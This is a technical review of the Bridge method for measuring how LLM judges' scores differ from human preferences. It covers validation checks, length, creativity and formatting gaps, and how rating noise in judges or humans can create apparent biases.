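Nobody knows exactly how far a real judge departs from human preferences, so Bridge's gap coefficients cannot be checked against a known answer. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore tested Bridge on judges they had deliberately biased and on simulated data, as well as applying it to BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena.

### Subtracting a feature from the latent score

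In the most tightly controlled check, they subtracted one formatting feature at a time from a judge's latent scores and fitted the model again. The estimated gap coefficients were:

| Feature subtracted | Bold or italic text | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Bold or italic text | −1.26 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Headers | −0.26 | −1.36 | −0.17 |
| Lists | −0.26 | −0.36 | −1.17 |

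The coefficient of the subtracted feature falls by exactly 1 each time, and the others do not change. The standard errors (0.21, 0.35 and 0.16) are also the same in every row.

No other result was possible. Write $Z' = Z^l - X_j$ for the judge's latent score after the subtraction of feature $j$. The part of the regression that involves the judge's score and this feature is then

$$
bZ^l + c_jX_j = b(Z' + X_j) + c_jX_j = bZ' + (c_j + b)X_j.
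$$

The regression can reproduce its old predictions exactly by adding $b$ to the feature's coefficient, and since those predictions were the best fit before, they still are. The new gap coefficient is

$$
-\frac{c_j + b}{b} = \gamma_j - 1.
$$

This holds for any human labels, even random ones, and whether or not the judge's latent score is a linear function of the human one. The check would catch a programming error, such as a wrong sign or a missing division by $b$. But it would succeed even if every assumption about the judge were false, so it cannot show that Bridge measures a real judge's bias correctly.

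### Asking the judge to penalise a feature

A more realistic check used the prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to give lower scores to answers with a particular kind of formatting. The table gives the new coefficients, with standard errors in brackets:

| Feature the prompt penalises | Bold or italic text | Headers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
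| Bold or italic text | −1.99 (0.29) | 0.47 (0.49) | −1.58 (0.23) |
| Headers | −0.07 (0.43) | −1.01 (0.71) | −3.06 (0.35) |
| Lists | −0.17 (0.32) | −0.23 (0.54) | −5.66 (0.26) |

The coefficient of the penalised feature fell in all three cases, and the instruction about lists had the cleanest effect. The instruction about headers did not work as intended. Under that instruction, the header coefficient is only 1.4 standard errors from zero while the list coefficient is almost nine, so an analyst who hadn't seen the prompt would conclude that somebody had told the judge to penalise lists.

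Maia Polo and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which they found to be consistently biased against lists. The published estimates fit two explanations. GPT-4o-mini may well have treated an instruction about headers as a reason to mark down structured answers in general. Or, because answers with headers often contain lists too, the regression may have assigned some of the header penalty to lists.

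They could have settled the matter without human labels. The judge's latent score for each answer is available with and without the instruction, so regressing the change in score on the three features, controlling for the original score, would show the instruction's effect. Comparing that effect with Bridge's estimates would test the method properly, because the size of the bias would be known.

### A curved link between the two latent scores

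The simulation of curvature does test an assumption. Maia Polo and colleagues drew human latent scores and three covariates from independent normal distributions, set the slope and all three gap coefficients to 1, and generated the judge's latent scores from

$$
Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^\top X + \delta\,(\gamma^\top X)^2.
$$

They then fitted the usual linear model, which has no squared term. The average absolute errors were:

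| Strength of the curvature (δ) | Slope | Gap coefficients | Human latent score | Probability of a human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.017 | 0.34 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.011 | 0.56 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 24.96 | 0.345 | 0.79 | 0.117 |

At $\delta = 5$, the gap coefficients are still roughly right, even though the model has learned almost nothing about which answers people like. Its error in the human latent score is 0.79, compared with 0.80 from giving every answer the average score.

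This happens because the simulated covariates are symmetric. The squared term is equally large for unusually low and unusually high values of a covariate, so it isn't correlated with the covariate. It acts as random noise, which shrinks $b$ and $c$ by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But noise with variance $\delta^2$ would raise the slope from 1 to about $1 + \delta^2$, which is close to the errors in the table. This suggests that the researchers rescaled the squared term to a variance of 1, because the formula as written gives it a variance of 18, which would produce much larger errors.

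Real features are often skewed. For example, most answers are of moderate length and a few are very long, so standardised length is positively correlated with its square. For a single standardised feature with a skewness of 2, a true gap coefficient of 1 and $\delta = 0.5$ without rescaling, the linear model would give a gap coefficient of about $1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. This problem is more likely on BigGen Bench, where the covariates describe single answers, than on Chatbot Arena, where they are differences between two answers and so roughly symmetric. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest adding squared features as covariates to guard against it, though this means estimating more coefficients.

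The simulation also leaves out judge noise and any correlation between the covariates and quality, which together can create an apparent gap.

### The features in the main study

Maia Polo and colleagues measured 47 features for the main study, all of which describe the answer and not the question. Most are simple counts and formulas, such as the number of words, question marks, list items or words like "however", along with readability indices and scores from two standard sentiment tools. The other ten are ratings by GPT-4o-mini.

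The grouping procedure started with 46 groups and reduced the number by one at a time until no two groups' principal components had a correlation above 0.7. GPT-4o-mini also rated factual accuracy, but no group on either benchmark includes that rating. Its omission could affect the other coefficients. For example, if long answers contain more mistakes and the judge detects them more often than people do, the judge will appear to undervalue length when it is penalising errors.

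The study used the 5,000 Chatbot Arena choices and the 2,780 BigGen Bench ratings, which cover 77 tasks and nine abilities such as planning and tool use. The researchers added a seventh judge, GPT-4 Turbo, for some analyses.

### Length, creativity and bold text

Three gaps stand out:

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Creativity, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
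| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.49 | −0.90 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| Prometheus 2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

All of these remain significant at the 5% level after the correction for multiple tests. Judges give less credit than people do for length and creativity, and more for bold text. For example, suppose people like two Chatbot Arena answers equally, and the answers differ only in that B is one standard deviation longer. The extra length multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 prefers B by $e^{-0.54}$, or 0.58.

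Only the length result appears on both benchmarks. On BigGen Bench, the coefficients for creativity lie between 0.02 and 0.09 and those for bold text between −0.08 and 0.01, and none is significant after the correction. BigGen Bench raters followed detailed rubrics, while Chatbot Arena users chose whichever answer they liked, so the two groups may have rewarded different things.

The length coefficient holds every other covariate fixed, which is unusual because longer answers normally have more paragraphs too. On BigGen Bench, the judges favour paragraphs and line breaks more than people do. For GPT-4.1-nano the coefficient for these is 0.35, so an answer one standard deviation above average in both length and number of paragraphs has a combined gap of $-0.83 + 0.35 = -0.48$.

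Maia Polo and colleagues also find that people reward positive sentiment more than judges do on BigGen Bench, and compare this with the result for creativity. The coefficient for the share of positive words is negative for all seven judges, from −0.12 to −0.31. But the coefficients for two other measures of positive tone, an overall score from the same sentiment tool and GPT-4o-mini's rating, are positive for all seven. Because the coefficients for these related measures have opposite signs, the data do not show whether judges undervalue a positive tone.

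### How many findings survive

For the six main judges, 90 of the 186 coefficients on BigGen Bench and 51 of the 222 on Chatbot Arena are significant at the 10% level before correction for multiple tests. After correction, 31 remain significant on BigGen Bench and 18 on Chatbot Arena. Those 18 are the gaps for length, creativity and bold text for each of the six judges.

With a random half of the data and no correction, the analysis again finds about 54 of the 90 gaps on BigGen Bench and 23 of the 51 on Chatbot Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues describe the method as quite robust, partly because 80% of the Chatbot Arena coefficients have the same result in the half sample as in the full one. That is only slightly better than calling every coefficient non-significant, which would match the full-data result 77% of the time. The half-sample results are better on BigGen Bench, where 90% of the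 gaps found in the half sample also appear in the full data.

### Do the judges share the same biases?

The coefficients follow a similar pattern across judges, and Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the models inherited common biases from similar training data and procedures. This is plausible, but the similarity is weaker evidence for it than it appears, because every fit uses the same human labels and covariates.

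On Chatbot Arena, the near-proportional pattern of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano holds for all seven judges, and each judge's creativity coefficient is between 59% and 68% of its length coefficient. This could follow from the formula $\gamma = -c/b$. If the regression coefficients $c$ on the features are about the same for every judge, the gap coefficients differ mainly through $b$, which scales all of a judge's gap coefficients by the same factor.

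Judges might have the same $c$ because they really share the same biases. But judges whose scores are pure noise would also have the same $c$, because the regression would ignore their scores and measure only how human choices depend on length, creativity and the rest. Real judges are much better than that, but any human preference that they all track poorly will have a similar effect.

Chance errors in the human labels also shift the estimated gaps in the same direction for every judge. If the Chatbot Arena sample happens to contain too many users who like long answers, the length gap will look too large for all seven judges. About 30 of the 37 covariates have the same sign for every judge, although only three are significant after the correction. If there were no real gaps and each judge were fitted on an independent sample, all seven signs would agree less than 2% of the time. Fitting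 each judge on different human labels would make the comparison fairer, because chance errors in the labels could not then make the results agree.

The differences between judges are more informative, because shared labels cannot easily create them. On BigGen Bench, the gap for writing quality is −0.38 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 2, but only −0.02 for GPT-4o-mini and Selene-1-Mini. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings of writing quality, so its small gap is not surprising. Selene-1-Mini's developers made it by training Llama 3.1 8B to act as a judge. That training seems to have removed most of the gap for writing quality but less than half of the gap for length, whereas a change of units would have shrunk both by the same proportion.

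### Technical and non-technical questions

Maia Polo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the Chatbot Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones, and fitted the model to each set. No gap was significant on the technical questions after correction for multiple tests. The researchers suggest that judges and people disagree mainly about subjective material, but note that the smaller samples reduced the tests' power.

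The estimates themselves give little support to this reading:

| Judge | Length, non-technical | Length, technical | Creativity, non-technical | Creativity, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.33 | −0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.90 | −1.06 | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.09 | −1.03 | −0.70 | −0.52 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −1.25 | −1.07 | −0.86 | −0.58 |
| Prometheus 2 | −1.67 | −0.92 | −1.07 | −0.48 |
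| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.45 | −1.10 | −1.64 | −0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −2.18 | −2.36 | −1.33 | −1.32 |

For the four OpenAI judges, the length gap is about as large on technical questions as on the others. Before the correction, the gap on technical questions is significant at the 5% level for all seven judges. After the correction, the three open judges also have no significant gap on non-technical questions, even though Llama's length coefficient is −2.45. The loss of significance is therefore most likely due to lower statistical power.

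The open judges have smaller gaps on technical questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The significance levels for Llama imply that its two length coefficients are at most about 1.3 standard errors apart. To find out whether the gaps depend on question type, an analyst would have to test the difference directly, for example by fitting all the questions together with an extra coefficient for length on technical ones.

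If the creativity gap arises because users come to Chatbot Arena to play with the models, it should shrink when they ask technical questions. The gap shrinks for the open judges and, to a lesser extent, for GPT-4o-mini, but it hardly changes for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1-nano.

### The conflict with length-controlled AlpacaEval

The length result contradicts the common assumption that LLM judges give too much credit for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known correction based on this assumption. For each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the evaluated model's answer with a baseline model's answer. The evaluated model's score is its average probability of winning.

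Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$
\sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,d_x\right).
$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, $d_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi$ lets the effect of difficulty vary between models. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the model's expected score if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

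The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. When the baseline model was prompted to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% without the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% with it. The benchmark's rank correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although this improvement was not quite significant ($p = 0.07$).

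Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the level of analysis. They compare judges with people on individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compare rankings of whole models. The choice of judge does not explain the conflict, since GPT-4 Turbo also has negative length coefficients in Bridge (−0.49 and −0.90).

This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the two regressions also measure different things. The AlpacaEval regression contains no human labels, so $\phi_m$ captures how much the judge favours longer answers for any reason, including real differences in quality. Bridge estimates how much more the judge favours them than people do, so its gap coefficient can be negative even when $\phi_m$ is positive. People do seem to prefer longer answers. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected because humans had similar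 biases on the data they analysed.

Removing credit for length may bring the ranking closer to human preferences because developers had tuned their models to score well with this particular judge. The models that fell furthest after the correction were open models trained on preference data. One of them, a version of Mistral from the company Snorkel, wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's and fell eight places. If such models wrote longer answers that were no better, a correction for length would improve the ranking even though people value length in ordinary answers.

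Formatting explains less of the difference. The AlpacaEval regression has no term for bold text, so its length term may absorb some of the judge's preference for bold text. But in Bridge's Chatbot Arena results for GPT-4 Turbo, increasing both length and bold text by one standard deviation still gives a combined gap of $-0.90 + 0.38 = -0.52$.

Raw comparisons between judges and people often give the opposite result from Bridge. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogues, the preference for longer answers was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code, the difference between LLM and human scores rose slightly with length, with a correlation of 0.18. The rise was not steady: LLM scores were 4.9 points below human scores for short answers, 1.2 for medium ones and 3.1 for long ones. Neither comparison holds quality fixed.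 If longer answers are better, a judge that spreads its ratings more widely could produce the same results with a gap coefficient of zero or below. Bridge allows for this through its slope, but judge noise can bias its estimate in the opposite direction.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval's correction needs both long and short answers from every model to estimate the effect of length, but AlpacaEval does not check that it has them. If a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, the regression has to extrapolate to how the judge would treat shorter ones. Evaluators could solve this by asking the model for answers of different lengths.

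Researchers still control for length, sometimes with a judge for which Bridge found a negative length gap. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 as its main judge, and the benchmark Arena-Hard-v2 adjusts for length when it combines the judge's choices into scores. This adjustment makes sense for a paper about training models, since a model in training can easily learn to write more. But Bridge's estimates imply that GPT-4.1 already gives length less credit than people do, so they suggest the opposite adjustment for predicting what people would choose.

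### Newer judges

All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published Bridge's gap coefficients for newer ones. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work. It cites Bridge and uses a similar model, in which each judge has a sensitivity to human preferences, like Bridge's slope, and a bias that a neural network estimates from features of the answers. The method is meant to place a new model in a human ranking before any person has rated it.

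The bias in that method differs from Bridge's gap because Zhou and colleagues assume that human choices depend only on which two models wrote the answers. If a model writes one unusually thorough answer and the judge rewards it, the method counts the reward as bias, even if people would also have preferred that answer. Its results therefore cannot show whether newer judges still reward length less than people do.

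Studies that test only judges cannot show this either. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, some of them newer. But a judge that ignores length would still have a negative gap if people reward length.

Repeating the Bridge analysis would need no new human labels, because both datasets are public. Getting the judges' probabilities is harder. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI's models still returned log-probabilities as of GPT-5.4, Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. A judge that returns log-probabilities needs one query for each of the 7,780 items, while estimating the probabilities by sampling each item 50 times takes 389,000 written judgments.

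## Noise in either rater can create an apparent bias

A judge may overlook a mistake in one answer and misread a joke in another, for reasons that no measured feature explains. Bridge assumes that judges have no such noise. Human ratings are noisy too, since two people often rate the same answer differently. Either kind of noise can make a judge look biased about length, even if the noise is unrelated to length.

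### Two ways to run the regression

Bridge predicts the human rating, so it compares long and short answers that the judge scored equally. An analyst can also compare long and short answers that people rated equally by predicting the judge's score from the human rating and the covariates.

Suppose that long answers are better on average and that the judge's scores are noisy but not biased by length. If the judge gives a long answer and a short one the same high score, the long one is probably better, because a noisy score doesn't cancel out the average difference in quality. People rate the long answer higher, so Bridge estimates that the judge undervalues length.

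Now suppose a person gives the two answers the same rating. By the same reasoning, the long answer is probably better, so the judge gives it a higher score, and in the second regression the judge appears to overvalue length.

### The size of the error in the linear case

The simplest version treats all scores as continuous. Let $Z^h$ and a single covariate $X$, such as length, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. Add judge noise $u$, with variance $\tau^2$, to Bridge's linear equation:

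$$
Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma X + u.
$$

Quality can be split into a part that length predicts and a part that it doesn't, $Z^h = \rho X + v$, where $v$ has variance $1-\rho^2$. Among answers of the same length, the judge's score varies by $\beta v + u$. A regression of the human score on $Z^l$ and $X$ therefore has the coefficients

$$
b = \frac{\beta(1-\rho^2)}{\beta^2(1-\rho^2)+\tau^2}, \qquad c = \rho - b(\beta\rho+\gamma).
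$$

Judge noise makes $b$ smaller, so the judge's score explains less of the quality difference between long and short answers, and the length coefficient $c$ absorbs the rest. Bridge's estimate of the gap is $-c/b$, which tends to

$$
\gamma - \frac{\rho\,\tau^2}{\beta(1-\rho^2)}.
$$

The error disappears if the judge has no noise or if length is unrelated to quality. Collecting more answers does not reduce it.

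For an unbiased judge with $\gamma = 0$, $\beta = 1$, $\rho = 0.3$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the coefficients are $b = 0.48$ and $c = 0.16$, so Bridge would estimate a gap of −0.33, an apparent bias against length. The judge's latent scores have a correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, so it is not an especially poor judge.

For the regression in the other direction, suppose that the human score contains noise with variance $\omega^2$. The length coefficient then tends to

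$$
\gamma + \beta\rho\,\frac{\omega^2}{1-\rho^2+\omega^2}.
$$

With $\omega^2 = 1$, the same unbiased judge has a coefficient of +0.16, an apparent liking for length. Only noise in the rating used as a predictor causes the error:

| Noise present | Gap when predicting the human rating | Gap when predicting the judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Judge only | −0.33 | 0 |
| Human only | 0 | +0.16 |
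| Both | −0.33 | +0.16 |

These illustrative numbers were chosen for convenience, and the formulas are only approximate for ordinal ratings. The approximation should be good in Bridge's direction, where the quality that the judge's score misses adds to the logistic noise in the human ratings. In this example, that shrinks $b$ and $c$ by about 7% each, so their ratio barely changes. The approximation is rougher in the other direction, because rounding human impressions to a few categories creates errors that depend on the quality of the answer.

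Judge noise does not invalidate Bridge's predictions of human ratings. If long answers are better than a noisy judge's scores indicate, adding credit for length is the right correction. But it is a mistake to interpret the length coefficient as the judge's bias for or against long answers.

### The dispute over salary discrimination

Labour economists argued about the same problem in the 1980s. The usual test for pay discrimination predicted salary from qualifications and gender. *Reverse Regression, Fairness, and Employment Discrimination* (Conway and Roberts, 1983) was among the papers that proposed predicting qualifications from salary and gender instead. In its data on 274 employees of a Chicago bank, the usual regression showed men earning about 16% more than women with the same qualifications. The reverse regression, converted to the same units, gave about 3%.

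The two methods sometimes led to opposite conclusions. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) cites Birnbaum's analysis of salaries at the University of Illinois. Men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, which suggests discrimination against women. But women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men with the same salary, which suggests discrimination against men.

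Goldberger's model matches the one above if we replace salary with the judge's score, measured qualifications with the human rating, and gender with length. When qualifications are measured with error, the usual regression overstates the advantage of the better-qualified group. Reverse regression, the direction Bridge uses, understates it unless productivity and gender determine salary exactly. Some advocates of reverse regression assumed that they do, arguing that an employer would hardly add a random amount to someone's pay. The equivalent assumption about a language model, that it never misjudges an answer for reasons outside the covariates, is much less plausible.

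Neither direction of regression is always right. Hull (2015), in *14.662 Recitation 10*, describes Goldberger's second model, in which measured qualifications help determine productivity instead of being a noisy measure of it. The usual regression is then unbiased, and reverse regression still gives too low an estimate even if employers pay exactly according to productivity and gender. Similarly, when a developer treats a panel's verdict as the standard itself, the verdict has no error by definition, and it is better to predict the judge's score from the verdict.

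*Wage discrimination*, an article in favour of reverse regression, also treats choosing a direction as choosing assumptions about how wages are set and what the unexplained part of them represents. The assumptions behind either direction can fail. Green and Ferber (1984), in *Employment Discrimination*, used a method suggested by Goldberger to test reverse regression on faculty salaries at a large university. If every qualification had been a noisy measure of the same productivity, their 11 estimates of discrimination should have agreed, but the estimates were statistically inconsistent with one another.

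### Predicting the judge's score from human ratings

The main study of LLM judges in the other direction is *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which is about self-bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, producing 5,364 answers, and then judged all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness, completeness and conciseness. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on each quality, and the mean of their ratings served as the human score $S$.

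Leaving out the subscripts for the prompt, the quality rated and the model that wrote the answer, the regression for judge $j$ is

$$
\tilde S_j = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,\text{Own} + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\text{Family} + \eta + \epsilon.
$$

Here $\tilde S_j$ is the judge's score, $\delta_j$ is its general leniency and $\beta_j$ is its sensitivity to human scores. "Own" equals 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "Family" equals 1 if another model from the same family did, as when GPT-4o rates GPT-3.5 Turbo. The term $\eta$ allows for differences between the six qualities. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers over answers from unrelated models with the same human scores.

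GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive self-bias, two older Claude models had almost none, and Llama 3 8B had negative self-bias. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their own families. The effects were small but could change a ranking, because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by 0.02, about the size of the self-bias.

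Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordered logit for each quality. Self-bias remained positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result does not depend on treating ratings as evenly spaced numbers. But the ordered logit still uses the human score as a predictor and does not correct for noise in it.

There was probably a lot of noise. The average Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict, was 0.28. If alpha is roughly the share of variation in one person's ratings that reflects real differences between answers, the share for an average of three people is

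$$
\frac{3 \times 0.28}{1 + 2 \times 0.28} = 0.54.
$$

By the same calculation, the share is 0.73 for helpfulness and completeness but only 0.33 for logical robustness. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that alpha can be misleading when most ratings are the same, and all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. But this regression depends on the amount of noise relative to real variation, and ratings have little real variation when nearly every answer gets a high one.

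If 46% of the variation in human scores is noise, an unbiased judge that writes better answers than the other models will seem to favour itself by roughly 46% of the real difference in quality, multiplied by its sensitivity to it. If that sensitivity is 1 and the judge's answers are really better by 0.043, noise would create an apparent self-bias of 0.02. A real difference of 0.043 is possible, though large when most averages lie within a range of 0.10.

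Some of the results fit this explanation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models, and Llama 3 8B was one of the two weakest. When the researchers removed the two weakest models, self-bias fell slightly for every judge, as expected if part of the bias came from differences in quality that the human scores missed. Noise less easily explains the positive self-bias of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model.

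Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in human ratings can inflate their estimates. When they replaced the human scores with averages from other LLM judges, they found similar self-bias, so random human error is less likely to explain the whole effect. However, LLM judges may share tastes that people do not have, and the regression would count those tastes as quality.

### How much of the length result could be noise

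Spiliopoulou and colleagues also added each answer's length to their regression. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores. Adding length hardly changed the estimates of self-bias.

Noise could explain why this seems to contradict the negative length coefficients in Bridge. If people prefer longer answers, human noise raises the length coefficient in the regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used. With a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality, a sensitivity of 1 and 46% noise, the increase would be about 0.15. A judge could therefore modestly dislike length even if its coefficient is near zero. Judge noise lowers Bridge's estimate, so its coefficients may be too negative.

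In the linear model, the true gap lies between the two estimates if the noise in the human ratings is independent of the noise in the judge's. Together, the studies therefore suggest a length gap that is negative but closer to zero than Bridge's figures. This evidence is weak because the two studies used different answers and mostly different judges. *Play Favorites* also included conciseness among its six qualities, which could by itself lower the scores of long answers.

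Noise could account for some of Bridge's length result, but nobody has shown that it does. The simulation by Maia Polo and colleagues could not have revealed the problem, because it set $\rho$ to zero. The weakest judges tend to have the largest length gaps. Noise would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in units.

An analyst could learn more from the existing labels. With several covariates, let $\delta_j$ be the coefficient of feature $j$ when human preference is predicted from the features alone, and let $V$ be the variance in human preference that they leave unexplained. Bridge's estimate for that feature then tends to

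$$
\gamma_j - \frac{\tau^2}{\beta V}\,\delta_j.
$$

If noise were the only cause, every gap coefficient would be the same negative multiple of $\delta_j$. The judges would seem to undervalue each feature that people like and overvalue each feature that they dislike, in the same proportion. Bold text has a positive gap on Chatbot Arena, so noise of this kind could explain that gap only if users prefer less bold text when all other features are equal.

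### Why a judge-noise term needs more data

The obvious remedy is to add the noise term $u$ to Bridge and estimate its variance along with everything else. With one human rating for each answer, this doesn't work. The rows below all fit the data in the example equally well, with the same variances and correlations among the judge's scores, the human ratings and length:

| Judge noise variance | Human noise variance | Slope | Gap coefficient for length |
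|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.48 | 2.10 | −0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.32 | 1.55 | −0.16 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.48 | 0 | 0.48 | +0.16 |

The top row is Bridge's result, and the bottom row is the result from the opposite regression. If the scores are normally distributed, an analyst cannot tell which row is right by collecting more answers, and needs separate information about one of the two noise variances.

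Repeated queries to the judge measure how much its ratings vary from one query to the next, but they don't detect mistakes it makes every time. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models, with ten judgments of each item under each of three prompts. The judges decided whether an answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

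With a correlation of $r$, $N$ judgments are as informative as $N/(1+(N-1)r)$ independent ones. Ten judgments were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 2. In Bridge, the sampling error that remains after 50 draws would shift the length gap in the example by only about −0.03. The stable part of the noise is the larger problem, and more draws do not affect it.

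Zhang and Martinez include such stable noise in a model for accept-or-reject judgments. Each item's probability of acceptance is drawn from a beta distribution whose average depends on whether the answer is correct. An extra parameter sets how widely these probabilities vary among items with the same true label. Without this parameter, the model's 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate missed the value calculated from human labels in all 42 settings. With it, the intervals for that rate and for the share of correct answers contained the true value 90% of the time on the balanced part of the benchmark.

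The model can also let the error rates depend on a covariate. Zhang and Martinez explain that the model still needs the noise parameter, because a covariate shifts the average error rate but does not describe the variation around it. The same is true of Bridge's covariates. Estimating the noise requires at least five judgments of each item, or two if some items have true labels. It also requires that the beta distribution reasonably describe how the judge's mistakes vary.

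### Repeated human ratings

Repeated human ratings are more useful because different people make at least partly different mistakes. If two people rate each answer independently, the variance of the difference between their ratings is twice the human noise variance. In the example it would be 2.00, so the human noise variance is 1.00, which means the third row of the table is correct and the judge has no length bias. Only a random subset of the answers needs a second rating, as long as the subset is large enough to estimate the variance well.

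The ordered logit fixes the size of an individual's noise in advance, so the second rating instead provides a direct test of Bridge's assumption that there is no judge noise. Under that assumption, two people's ratings of an answer would be related only through the judge's latent score and the covariates. If the ratings agree more closely than that, people are responding to something that the judge's score and the covariates miss. Chatbot Arena's data do not allow this test, because only one user votes on each pair.

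An analyst who predicts the judge's score from human ratings can also simply average more people. The error then falls quite slowly. The table assumes that human latent scores have a variance of 1, that each person's noise has the logistic variance of 3.29, and that the judge is unbiased:

| People rating each answer | Noise variance of the average | Apparent length coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.29 | +0.24 |
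| 3 | 1.10 | +0.16 |
| 10 | 0.33 | +0.08 |
| 30 | 0.11 | +0.03 |

Measuring the noise with a second rating and correcting for it therefore needs far fewer ratings than trying to average it away. Both methods assume that people's errors are independent. If most people overrate confident answers, both methods treat that shared error as part of an answer's quality. This is acceptable if the aim is to match human preferences, but not if the aim is to find the correct answers.

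### Simulation-extrapolation

Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) corrects a regression for noise in a predictor when the variance of that noise is known. The analyst adds increasing amounts of random noise to the predictor and refits the regression each time. The analyst then extends the trend in the coefficients backwards to estimate their values for a noise-free predictor.

In the example where human noise has a variance of 1, the apparent length coefficient is 0.157. Adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 0.206, and adding noise with a variance of 2 raises it to 0.230. The exact curve through these points gives a coefficient of zero at zero noise. A quadratic curve, which is a common choice, gives 0.08, so it removes only about half of the error.

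Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, used SIMEX in a study of 16,940 responses from research interviews. GPT-5.4 rated how much each response contributed to the study's findings, along with features such as its relevance to the research question and its spontaneity, meaning how far it went beyond the interviewer's question. The researchers then predicted the contribution from the features:

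| Feature | Usual coefficient | Coefficient after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.922 | 1.320 |
| Personal meaning | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 |

Spontaneity's coefficient was significant before the correction (p < 0.001) but shrank almost to zero after it. This is probably because spontaneous responses also tend to be relevant, so when relevance was measured with noise, part of its effect showed up in the coefficient for spontaneity. Noise can create an apparent gap for a covariate in Bridge in the same way.

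SIMEX depends on an accurate estimate of the noise. Ivey and colleagues based their estimate on Krippendorff's alpha from 100 interview excerpts, each rated by three people. Their method also assumes that errors in different ratings are unrelated, which is doubtful because the same model rated both the features and the contribution. To apply SIMEX to Bridge, an analyst would first have to use repeated human ratings to estimate the variance of judge noise relative to human preference.

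### Known human error rates

For accept-or-reject labels, two error rates can describe human noise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct a judge's estimated error rates when the human labels are imperfect.

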